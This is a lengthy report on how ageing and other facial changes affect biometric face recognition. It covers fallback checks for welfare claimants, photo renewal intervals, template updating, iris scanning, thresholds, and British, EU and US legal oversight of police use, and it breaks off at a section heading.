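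The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A photo that no longer resembles its owner arguably breaks that rule, and this could become the most useful argument for people whose faces have changed.

### Whether the alternative works

India also guarantees an alternative on paper. UIDAI (2026) states that the Aadhaar Act forbids denying benefits to eligible people because authentication failed, and that they get another means of identification. The cases above allow a check of such promises:

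| Person refused | Alternative on paper | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manjang | Review by Uber staff | Uber removed him |
| Ghisi Devi | Fingerprint or code sent by phone | Bent fingers, and no linked phone |
| Renu | Code sent by phone | Her husband had the phone, in Delhi |
| Preeti | New Aadhaar photo | The server was down on both of her trips |

Journalists and lawyers took up these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often alternatives fail. The alternatives mostly failed because they required something the person didn't have, or depended on a working office some distance away.

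The two checks also tend to fail for the same people, since a lifetime of farm work can wear down fingerprints while age changes the face. Offering a second biometric therefore helps less than it seems to. If Rajasthan's failure rates were shares of people and the two failures were unrelated, about 7% of pensioners would fail both checks. If everyone who failed the fingerprint check also failed the face check, 24% would fail both.

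*Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) examines the burden that fallback checks place on families in rural Rajasthan who collect grain using fingerprint scans. After three failed scans they need a code sent to a registered phone, so they must keep a phone number active and travel to update their record when the number changes. Many send their children instead, because children's fingerprints scan more easily. The children miss school, though the system can record the check as a success. Families who can pass neither check get no grain that month, although the Act says they should.

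In February 2026 the government let pregnant women and new mothers register for rations with another document, such as a voter card. A supervisor must approve this first, and Rizwan reports that the women still have to pass a face check. Those who can't come in person can nominate someone to collect the food. There is a helpline, but Preeti and the other women Rizwan interviewed had never heard of it.

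A better test of an alternative would be to count how many refused people got their benefit another way and how long it took. India can't do this from its central records because UIDAI doesn't record what each check was for. Its logs can show that a face failed to match, but not whether the person went without a pension or a month's food.

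## Technical safeguards: newer photos, better capture, thresholds and second factors

An alternative to the face check helps people only after the check has refused them. Operators can also make refusals rarer, mainly by keeping stored photos up to date.

### Replacing old photos

Re-enrolment reduces missed matches because it brings a person's scores back up to where they started. It doesn't change the scores between photos of different people.

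To set an interval, an operator measures how fast same-person scores fall among its users and chooses the highest false non-match rate (FNMR) it will accept. It then works out when ageing photos will reach that rate. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the average score and the threshold after t years, in standard deviations, is

gap = (s − d × t − T) ÷ √(σ² + v² × t²)

Here s is the average score at enrolment, d the average fall per year, T the threshold, σ the standard deviation of scores at enrolment, and v the standard deviation of the yearly fall between people. A gap of 2.05 gives an FNMR of 2%, and a gap of 1.64 gives 5%. The table uses the invented example from earlier sections (s = 0.70, σ = 0.08, T = 0.50) and assumes that children's scores fall two and a half times as fast as adults':

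| Group | d | v | Years until the FNMR is 2% | Years until the FNMR is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.008 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Children | 0.020 | 0.010 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

For a service with a million adult users, a 2% limit means taking about 250,000 new photos a year, compared with 135,000 for a 5% limit.

An operator that measures the fall in match scores only from successful checks will underestimate it, because the data leave out people whose scores have dropped below the threshold. The operator also needs to include failed attempts by people who then proved their identity another way.

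Official intervals for renewing biometrics can have little evidence behind them. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025) makes this criticism of Canada's NEXUS scheme for frequent travellers, which renews children's biometrics every five years, and India's Aadhaar, which does so at ages 5 and 15. The criticism concerns iris scans, which the paper suggests could last longer. For faces, the ten years between Aadhaar updates look far too long, since face recognition in NIST's tests failed to recognise about one in five young teenagers after ten years.

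Face recognition loses accuracy much sooner than that with schoolchildren's photos. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (Hossain and Schuckers, 2026) used photos of children aged 4 to 14, taken at school every six months for about three years. The equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, rose from 1.18% after six months to 2.49% after three years. At the much stricter thresholds that services use, more children would fail to match their own earlier photos.

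A new photo every two or three years until the late teens would fit this evidence. For people who enrol after 30, ten years seems reasonable, because NIST found that misses rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years. Ganmati and colleagues suggest five to ten years for templates on smart cards, but they don't derive that interval from the drift they measured.

Scheduled photo updates can't anticipate sudden changes such as a new beard. People may also find repeated enrolment intrusive and boring, according to *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (Orrù, Marcialis and Roli, 2019). An operator can deal with sudden changes by offering a new photo on request, and by prompting anyone whose scores have been low several times in a row. Police can't ask wanted people for new photos, so for a watchlist they can only choose the newest photo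 they hold of each person.

Each new photo also creates an opportunity for fraud. A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces so that both match it, and all the modern algorithms NIST has tested are vulnerable to morphs. Grother and colleagues cite more than 1,000 reported cases across the European Union. They recommend that offices take the photo themselves or use certified photographers or secure booths. This requires the user to make a trip, and Preeti, the pregnant woman in India who tried to update her Aadhaar photo, made two unsuccessful ones.

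### Templates that update themselves

A system can also renew a template without asking the person to do anything. It starts from a photo taken under supervision and, when a later image scores above an updating threshold, adds a new template to the stored ones. This threshold is stricter than the one for letting the person in. Each comparison then spans months instead of years. In the invented example, yearly updates would keep an adult's FNMR at about 0.8%, compared with 9.0% for a ten-year-old photo.

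Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, describe two ways that updating stored templates goes wrong. They worked on typing rhythm, but the problem is the same for faces. If the updating threshold is too low, the system stores an impostor's template, and later compares the impostor with their own face. If the threshold is too high, the system skips the genuine images that differ most from the old photo, which are the ones it needs. Suppose entry takes a score of 0.50 and updating takes 0.65. Someone whose scores have fallen to 0.55 still gets in, but their template never changes, and the system refuses them once their scores fall below 0.50.

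Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, tested updating on 46 people who had posted daily photos of themselves on YouTube, some for up to twelve years. The system began with five photos of each person and worked through the rest in order:

| Method | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|
| No updating | 2.54% |
| Add every image above the updating threshold | 2.70% |
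| Keep only the five most typical templates per person | 0.62% |

Simple updating didn't help, and the share of impostors' templates grew over time. The difference between 2.54% and 2.70% is too small to mean much, because the rates varied by more than that between batches of photos. Keeping only typical templates worked far better, probably because it removed images with odd lighting or expressions, where different people's templates overlap. The test set the updating threshold at a false match rate of 1%, which lets in many more strangers than a real service would. The network was an early one, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current software.

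Apple's Face ID already updates its stored face data. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the phone may use the template from a successful match for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. If a face narrowly fails and the user enters the passcode straight away, the phone takes another picture and adds its template to the stored data. The phone treats the passcode as proof of identity, so it can adapt to someone who has just shaved off a beard. But a brother who looks similar and knows the passcode could get his own face added in the same way. To limit this risk, the phone discards the new data if the user stops matching against it.

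A public service could likewise update a template only after confirming the person's identity with a card, a code or a check by staff. It should also keep the original photo so that staff can check whether the template has come to resemble somebody else.

### Several photos of each person

A system with several reference photos of a person compares a new image with each and uses the best score. This helps people whose appearance varies, such as a man who sometimes has a beard. In the invented example, if a beard lowers his score by 0.08 and he has enrolled only a clean-shaven photo, the FNMR on his bearded days is 6.7%. If he enrols both with and without a beard, the FNMR stays near 0.6%. Face ID also stores the face in a variety of poses.

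In a search, every extra photo gives strangers another chance to match. At a threshold of 0.50, a gallery of 10,000 photos has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 3.3%. A second photo of each person would raise it to about 6.6%. Storing several photos per person therefore has less of a drawback in verification than in a watchlist search. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) cites guidance that suggests considering several images of a person where they are available, and its own test gallery had 180,000 custody photos of about 116,000 people.

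### Taking a better photo

Image-quality software scores a photo for faults such as blur, a turned head or bad lighting, so the operator can retake it while the person is still there. This matters most at enrolment, because a bad reference photo lowers every later score. ISO/IEC 29794-5 is the international standard for measuring face image quality. Grother and colleagues give 640 by 480 pixels as the minimum size for an enrolment photo, which is only 0.3 megapixels, the same as the old passport images. They give about 1,600 by 1,200 as the best size.

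The best figures on image quality come from iris scans. Venkataswamy and colleagues used two programs to compare children's irises, and in 96% of the comparisons that both programs wrongly rejected, the poorer image scored below 45 out of 100 for quality. A check that rejected images scoring below 45 would have caught nearly all of these cases, but the figure doesn't show how many usable images it would also have rejected.

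Retaking an underexposed photo of a dark-skinned person with the same exposure produces another dark picture. The camera has to set its exposure for the face instead of the whole scene, or combine several exposures to keep detail in both the highlights and the shadows. Some cameras that detect faces already do this. A city can buy these cameras for its own offices but can't choose the phones people use at home.

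Stricter quality checks also turn more people away at the camera. Staff need to be able to override the software when it mistakes a facial difference for a fault in the photo, and the operator should compare how often it rejects photos from different groups.

### Training and replacing the algorithm

Developers can train a network to tolerate ageing. Hossain and Schuckers trained the open network MagFace further on photos of four-fifths of the children in their dataset and tested it on the rest, about 66 children. In one version they added 3,500 synthetic faces made by an image generator. The table gives the equal error rates:

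| Extra training | After 6 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Real photos | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Real photos and synthetic faces | 0.07% | 0.98% |

The best version did better after three years than the version without extra training did after six months. But most of the improvement from the training was present from the start. Errors rose by 0.91 percentage points over the three years, compared with 1.31 without it, so the children's photos still went out of date.

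Hossain and Schuckers think the synthetic faces helped by showing the same child's face at more ages. But they discarded every synthetic face that closely resembled a real child in the training set, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. All the photos also came from the same schools under the same lighting, so some of the gain may come from the network adapting to those conditions. A school service should test the method on its own pupils before relying on it.

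For most operators, the practical step is to buy a newer algorithm, recompute every stored template and choose a new threshold on its score scale. Grother and colleagues quote 0.5 and 1.4 seconds per template for two algorithms. At those speeds, one processor would need 110 to 308 days for the 19 million photos in the Police National Database, but 100 processors would need only one to three days. Licences, testing and staff time probably cost more than the computing.

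Recomputing templates requires the stored photos, and keeping them creates a privacy risk. When Face ID launched in 2017, the phone stored encrypted enrolment images so that it could run them through later versions of the network, according to Help Net Security's *How Apple's Face ID works, learns, and protects*. Apple now says that Face ID discards face images as soon as it computes the templates. That works for a phone, whose owner can enrol again in under a minute, but a benefits office with a million users would have to call them all in to enrol again.

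### Setting the threshold for the worst-affected group

Grother and colleagues advise operators to set the threshold using the group with the most false matches. To do this, an operator chooses a limit for the false match rate or false positive identification rate (FPIR), measures that rate for each group at several thresholds, and uses the lowest threshold that keeps every group within the limit.

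Suppose police will tolerate a false match in up to 3% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery. In NPL's results for Cognitec's software, a threshold of 0.80 meets that limit on average, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2.7%, but the rate for Black women is 9.9%. At 0.85, the next threshold in the results, the rate falls to 1.2% for Black women and 0.2% on average, but the share of people the software misses rises from 1.0% to 2.6%.

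Those misses come from sharp, recent photos. In the invented example, raising the threshold to 0.60 to protect a group with more false matches gave an FNMR of 10.6% for people whose faces haven't changed, but it would give 40.1% for people whose scores have fallen by 0.08. The extra misses fall mainly on people with old photos, including those in the group that the higher threshold protects. Wilding and Boffey reported that British police chiefs dropped their higher threshold within a month in 2024 because of complaints about lost leads. A better algorithm and newer photos make a strict threshold much easier to keep.

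Even a modest tightening of the match threshold affects changed faces most. NIST's new guidelines cut the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. In the invented example, that change raises the threshold from 0.36 to 0.42 and the false non-match rate for changed faces from 0.06% to 0.66%.

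A service used only by children should set its threshold using data from children. Venkataswamy and colleagues tested iris programs on children, and one wrongly refused 2.65% of them at its default threshold, which its developers had set for adults. A threshold based on the children's own data cut this to 0.29%, with a false match rate of about 0.1%. Because the researchers chose and tested that threshold on the same children, it would probably work slightly less well for other children.

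### Adding a second factor

Suppose that a face check wrongly refuses 2% of genuine users and a fallback, such as a fingerprint, wrongly refuses 3%. If passing either one is enough and their errors are independent, only 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of users fail both. Wrong acceptances roughly add up, because an impostor has two chances. In the table, the face check wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 10,000 and the fallback 1 in 1,000:

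| Rule | Genuine users refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either check is enough | 0.06% | 11 in 10,000 |
| Both checks required | 4.9% | 1 in 10 million |

If passing either check is enough, the system is only as secure as the weaker one, since an impostor will choose it. When the fallback is a code, a relative who knows it gets in every time. Requiring both checks suits a secure laboratory but would be a poor choice for pensions.

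Errors in the two checks are often not independent, because the same people have trouble with both. Suppose that 5% of users are frail, and that the face check refuses 20% of them and the fallback 30%. If the overall refusal rates stay at 2% and 3%, 0.32% of users fail both checks, five times as many as with independent errors. In a service with 200,000 users, that is about 630 people instead of 120, and about 600 of them are frail. The operator can't see this from the two separate error rates, so it has to count the people who fail both.

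A fallback is less likely to fail for the same people if it requires different abilities from the face check. Someone who can't hold still for a camera may also struggle with an iris scanner but could show a card.

### Iris recognition

Iris scanners photograph the pattern of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, in near-infrared light. Researchers have disagreed about whether this pattern ages. Baker, Flynn and colleagues (2011) found in *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse* that false rejections rose with time for all three algorithms they tested. A later NIST study of two large operational datasets found no widespread ageing over periods of up to nine years, according to Biometric Update's *Iris recognition not affected by ageing*. The study left out medical conditions and injuries, which can affect recognition quickly and severely and are presumably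 more common among pensioners.

Venkataswamy and colleagues provide the best evidence on children. They followed 276 children at schools in Potsdam, New York, who had enrolled between the ages of 4 and 12. They photographed the children's irises about every six months between 2016 and 2024, with a break during the pandemic, and compared the first images with others taken up to eight and a half years later. At a false match rate of about 0.1%, the average false non-match rate was 0.20% for the commercial program VeriEye and 0.33% for the open program OpenIris. The team describes the rates as consistently below 0.5%, but OpenIris reached 2.42% for left eyes at one interval, with eight failures in 330 comparisons.

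The iris results are much better than those for faces. The iris programs had equal error rates between 0.09% and 0.32% over the whole period, while Hossain and Schuckers' best face network reached 0.98% after only three years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different equipment and probably different children. Venkataswamy and colleagues suggest that an enrolment at age seven or later could last 10 to 12 years, but they followed no one for that long, and their data support about eight years.

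Iris scanning also tells identical twins apart, which face recognition can't do reliably. But it needs a special camera, which ordinary CCTV can't replace, and a person who can hold still and look into it. Children who enrolled at four or five had lower scores, mainly because they moved, blinked or looked away. Scores also fell when the pupil was much wider in one image than in the other, so the lighting has to be similar each time.

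In the same study, the two programs' errors were far from independent. Both programs processed the same 45,927 pairs of images, each pair showing the same child's eye. VeriEye wrongly rejected 72 pairs and OpenIris 144. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one pair would be expected to fail in both programs, but 52 did. All the failures came from 26 children. Venkataswamy and colleagues call the programs' failures independent because their scores were only weakly correlated, but they calculated that correlation from the failed pairs alone.

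| Rule | Genuine pairs rejected | Pairs of strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriEye alone | 0.16% | 0.062% |
| Either program accepts | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Both programs must accept | 0.36% | 0.002% |

Accepting a match from either program corrected only 20 of VeriEye's 72 failures and doubled the false matches. Running two programs on one bad image therefore does little to keep genuine users from being refused, though requiring both to accept protects well against impostors. A second image, or a different kind of evidence, would help genuine users more.

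### Liveness checks

Liveness checks, also called presentation attack detection, are meant to stop people using a printed photo, a screen or a mask to pass as someone else. Some flash coloured lights at the face or ask the user to move, while others only analyse the picture. In a 2023 NIST report, Grother and colleagues tested 82 picture-only algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of attack. Many detected printed photos, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well, but none worked well on every type. Video gave better results than single images, and combining several algorithms also helped. These checks look for a fake in front of the camera, so a service also needs protection against people who feed a false video directly into the app. Liveness checks also wrongly reject some genuine users. If the liveness check wrongly rejects 1% of them and the face comparison 2%, about 3% fail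 in total, so an operator should ask the vendor for the combined rate.

### Testing before purchase and in use

Three kinds of test answer different questions about a system:

| Test | What testers do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology test | Run algorithms on stored images | Large, cheap and repeatable | Leaves out the camera and the staff |
| Scenario test | Send volunteers through a mock-up of the real site | Shows how people and cameras interact | Usually limited to a few hundred people |
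| Operational test | Measure the real system with its real users | Shows actual performance | Testers may never learn who the impostors were |

ISO/IEC 19795-1 gives general principles for testing and reporting biometric performance, and 19795-2 covers technology and scenario tests. NPL followed both in its Cognitec test. ISO/IEC 30107 covers liveness checks. Following a standard makes results easier to compare, but the test photos may still differ from those a city will use.

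A buyer can use NIST's technology tests to draw up a shortlist, then run a scenario test with its own cameras. British police did something similar. The London and South Wales forces already knew from NIST that their algorithm performed well, and they asked NPL to test it in operational conditions, according to the police web page *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. The second step matters because Corsight's software found 89% of volunteers in NPL's test but only about half in Chelmsford.

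NPL's tests can't measure the effect of ageing, because all the volunteers' photos date from 2022. To measure it, a buyer needs pairs of photos of the same person taken five, ten and fifteen years apart. An agency that renews passports or licences already has such pairs and can run them through each vendor's software without recruiting volunteers.

The number of people tested matters more than the number of photos. If a test finds no errors in n independent comparisons, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. To show that the FNMR is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 people with no failures. Checking three intervals in four demographic groups would take 3,600 people, too many for most scenario tests but few for an agency with millions of old photos.

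Once the system is running, the operator should record each check's score, the age of the reference photo, and whether a refused person then proved their identity another way. Plotting confirmed wrongful refusals against photo age shows whether the renewal interval is too long, and for which groups.

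## Laws and oversight for police and public cameras

A police force may know that its watchlist photos are old, or that its software mistakes one person for another, and still do nothing unless a rule requires it to act. The rules for cameras in public places come from human rights law, data protection law, police guidance and a few statutes written for face recognition. Very few of them mention changes in people's faces.

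### When police may use live cameras

Britain has no statute on police face recognition, so judges set the first limits. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets public bodies interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". People must be able to read the rules and foresee how they will work, and the rules must not let individual officers decide as they please. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges of Cardiff, that South Wales Police's policies failed this test. One watchlist category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, and the policies gave no criteria for where the cameras could go.

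The next big case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), began with a false match near London Bridge in February 2024. The Met's cameras matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist photo of his brother, who was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring him. Officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024 and paid to settle Thompson's claim about the old one.

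The two claimants then challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists the three uses the policy permits: at crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations at major events and critical sites, and at places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be.

Hotspots are the broadest of these. The Met divides London into hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner, and scores them by the number of crimes in three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which they happened. An area qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district. About 15,000 such hexagons would cover London, so between 3,800 and 7,600 could qualify, depending on how many meet both criteria. The Met may also place cameras on access routes up to about 300 metres from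 a hotspot.

The claimants argued that the police could choose almost any busy place for live facial recognition. The judges replied that footfall is not a criterion, that many busy places don't qualify, and that a broad power is lawful if rules govern its use. They did not decide whether scanning crowds is proportionate, because the claimants hadn't raised the question. Page examines these limits of the ruling in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

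The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statute allowing police to use the technology only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". Bridges's lawyers had asked for a stricter condition, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought might be there, but the courts held that existing law didn't require it. The statute would require only a little more than the courts did, because someone on a list of 15,000 people could be present in almost any part of London.

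The European Union's AI Act is much more restrictive. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using face recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. London police can put suspected thieves on a hotspot watchlist, but ordinary theft is not on the Act's list of serious crimes.

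In the United States, the rules vary by city and state. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Several states allow searches with conditions. Maine, for example, mostly limits them to serious crimes and requires probable cause that the unidentified person committed one.

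Hong Kong is expanding its camera network without a comparable list of permitted purposes. In October 2025 its Security Bureau told legislators that a police programme would grow from about 4,000 street cameras to about 60,000 by 2028. Officials said police would use face recognition on these cameras to track suspects. The city's privacy law limits the use of data for new purposes but exempts data used to fight crime.

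### Who authorises a deployment or a search

In London, as in Essex, the police authorise their own deployments. The application must include assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection, and the senior officer must refuse it if the deployment would be disproportionate. A commander can stop a deployment at any time.

Searches of recorded images need less approval. Under the Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, a trained user can search the custody photos, the only gallery that is always available, after filling in a form. A superintendent must approve any temporary gallery built for one investigation, except in urgent cases. The software also compares images of most suspects with a store of unidentified faces from unsolved crimes, so one search can link several investigations.

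The AI Act requires a judge or an independent authority to approve in advance each real-time use of face recognition by police. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. Liberty wants Britain to adopt the same rule.

For recorded images, the AI Act requires approval within 48 hours, except when police are first identifying a suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. That duty doesn't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment moved the date for the Act's duties on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the change affects law enforcement systems. The ban on real-time identification, with its exceptions and approval rule, already applies.

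Massachusetts has stricter rules than Britain for face recognition searches of recorded images, because its police generally need a court order before a state agency or the FBI runs a search for them.

### What accuracy a force must prove

Bridges also won on equality law. Under the equality duty, public bodies in Britain must consider how their actions affect people with protected characteristics, and the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. A force can't rely on a vendor's assurance. The National Physical Laboratory's tests are the kind of check the court had in mind, although it set no error rate for a force to meet. The claimants in the Thompson case brought no challenge under the equality duty, so the court didn't develop this point there.

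The government promises that the new law will require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. It also says that the algorithm police forces can adopt from 2027 to search recorded images is "without bias". The National Physical Laboratory's results support that claim only at certain thresholds, so a useful statute would have to specify the threshold as well as the software.

Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues want repeated checks of thresholds, image quality and street conditions, along with rules for building the test datasets. Those rules matter for faces that have changed, because the National Physical Laboratory has tested only with recent photos.

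Since 2022, Virginia law has allowed police to use only algorithms that correctly matched at least 98% of people in a NIST test on a relevant set of photos, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The 98% requirement does not limit false matches. An algorithm can also qualify on recent mugshots but do much worse on old photos. Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm, for example, would fall below 98% on border photos taken ten or more years apart.

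The United States has no general rule on how accurate face recognition in shops must be, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against Rite Aid in December 2023. It accused the pharmacy chain of failing to test its software before using it on customers and of filling its watchlist with poor-quality images. The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company has since closed its stores, so the order now matters mostly as a warning to other retailers.

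### What a match may justify

Under the Met's policy for live cameras, an alert alone doesn't give officers grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone. They should make further enquiries first. An alert must not lead automatically to a conversation, though officers are generally expected to approach the person. Officers who honestly believe they must arrest an uncooperative person can do so before checking, but must then check as soon as they reasonably can.

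Under the policy, officers at the scene decide how much doubt is enough to let someone go. In Thompson's case, under the old policy, the officers had doubts but still made him prove who he was.

The AI Act already forbids decisions with an adverse legal effect on someone if they are based only on a real-time match. From December 2027, two trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to police or border work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so it could be missing in the cases where it matters most.

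Requiring a second reviewer can also cause more genuine matches to be missed when faces have changed. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of strangers and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine matches because the person looks different now. If the two judge independently and both must accept a match, wrong acceptances fall to 1%, but wrong rejections rise to 19%. Real reviewers tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, so wrong acceptances would fall by less. A second reviewer is probably still worthwhile when a match could lead to an arrest.

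Detroit has the strictest American rules on arrests that follow a face recognition result. The city agreed to them in June 2024 to settle the case of Robert Williams, whom its police had arrested for another man's theft. Police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or solely because a witness picked the person from a lineup that followed directly from one. They can't hold such a lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Officers must take training on the technology's errors, and the city agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

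The lineup rule is the most valuable of these because it addresses cases where a witness confirms a likeness that the software has already selected. Many other laws don't go that far. In Maryland, for instance, a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, but a lineup pick could supply the remaining evidence. Virginia bars police from using a match at all to establish probable cause in a warrant application, though a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence.

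### How long police and shops keep the photos

Essex Police and London's police delete watchlists within a day and camera footage within a month. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal called the instant deletion of unmatched faces "crucial", so a force that kept them would probably lose a legal challenge.

Police keep custody photos much longer. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met had breached the right to private life by keeping photos of people it never charged or convicted. The UK government's *Custody Image Review* (2017) considered whether the rules had kept up with such judgments and with automated face searches. Since that review, people without a conviction have been able to ask the police to delete their photos, and the force should normally agree. But they have to ask, and in 2026 police inspectors still found photos that forces should have deleted.

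Any time limit on keeping photos also limits how old a reference photo can get. The clearest example is the FTC's Rite Aid order, which requires the company to delete any face data within five years of collecting it. The FTC set this limit to protect privacy, and for adults it is stricter than accuracy requires, since good algorithms still recognise most adults from photos well over five years old.

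Deletion also shrinks the gallery, so there are fewer lookalikes for each search to return. But police sometimes lose their only photo of someone they later want to find.

### Who inspects

Several bodies oversee British police forces. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the police inspectorate examines how forces work, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner promotes good practice. The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (February 2026) supports responsible police use of face recognition but states that data protection law must stay central to any new system.

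The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes to merge and expand the existing oversight roles in one independent body that could monitor forces and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. A statutory code of practice would set the detailed rules for police, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that ministers intend to put the framework in the Police Reform Bill and that it would also cover some safeguarding work by other public bodies in England and Wales.

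William Webster, the current commissioner, replied on 17 November. In February he had told ministers that the framework needed a meaningful regulatory regime (Webster, 2026, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan, including the single body and its powers, but notes that ministers haven't settled which safeguards will go into the statute and which into the code, how to measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a given product works well enough, or how the rules will bind businesses. Webster also asks whether the body will have enough money and specialist staff.

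Who judges each product matters most for accuracy. An inspector who can only check paperwork would see that a police force had commissioned a test, but might not notice that the test used same-day photos.

Scotland already has a statutory code, which its parliament approved in 2022, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. Police Scotland hasn't used live facial recognition, so nobody knows how well the code would control it. The code did not prevent the force from searching recorded images without a specific policy for doing so.

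### How a person can complain

People in Britain can complain to the police force or the ICO, or go to court, even if no camera has misidentified them. The cameras had only scanned Bridges, and the Met accepted that Carlo could bring a human rights claim without a false match. But the case she and Thompson brought lasted almost two years, and the High Court refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered because it was deciding only whether the policy was clear enough to be lawful.

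People whom police found through a recorded image may never learn that a search took place, which makes it harder for them to complain. The Rite Aid order offers one way to deal with this. If the company used such a system again, it would have to notify customers when it put them on a watchlist and when it acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. Police can't warn a fugitive this way, but they could tell people afterwards that a search had led to their arrest.

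A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face templates without written consent, but it doesn't cover government agencies. Hong Kong residents can complain to the city's privacy commissioner, who can order an organisation to correct its handling of data.

### Which rules deal with changed faces

British police guidance deals most directly with changes in a person's face. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), part of the national guidance for England and Wales, tells forces to use the most up-to-date or suitable image they have. If the image is old and the person may have aged or changed significantly, forces should consider whether it is still likely to produce an alert.

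The College also asks forces to record whether a watchlist includes anyone under 18, anyone under 13, or anyone with a disability that could affect recognition, such as a facial injury or the effects of facial surgery. Officers should take legal and technical advice before adding a child under 13 or a person with such a disability. If the police photo is out of date, a senior officer can approve a newer one from another source, such as a private company or a member of the public. Using newer photos could help find more people, but with some loss of privacy.

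This guidance is sensible, but it sets no maximum age for a photo. An officer also can't judge the chance of an alert without knowing how fast match scores fall as photos age in the force's software, and nobody has published that rate for the Met's software. The College also requires forces to load the watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment, which keeps the list of names current but doesn't ensure that the photos are recent. Because old photos mostly cause missed matches, the guidance does more to help police find people than to protect passers-by.

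Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* reports that a live camera matched a wanted person with a photo about twenty years old. The Met said that such a match depends on the quality of the original photo, and that features such as the distance between the eyes don't change radically with age. However, current networks don't simply measure such distances, and ageing lowers their match scores. One success also doesn't show how many people with equally old photos walked past undetected.

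The Met's policy on recorded images tells officers that people have a greater expectation of privacy in photos taken before a gender transition. It would be just as useful to warn officers that such photos may no longer match.

The Bridges ruling applied the equality duty to race and sex, but the duty also covers age, disability, pregnancy and gender reassignment. A police force that never checks how well its software works on people after surgery or transition may therefore be breaking the law. However, the time since a photo was taken is not a protected characteristic.

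The other rules touch on changed faces only indirectly:

| Rule | Bearing on changed faces |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general duty of accuracy from December 2027, with no limit on the age of photos |
| Planned British statute | Tests for bias by age, but nothing announced on the age of photos |
| American city bans | Prevent these errors by preventing the searches |
| Virginia's 98% rule | Covers them only if the chosen test includes old photos |
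| Detroit settlement | No limit on the age of photos, although the search had returned an expired driving licence photo of Williams |
| Rite Aid order | Five-year deletion keeps old photos off watchlists |
| Hong Kong's privacy law | Data must be accurate for its purpose, which an outdated photo arguably isn't |

### The case for a ban

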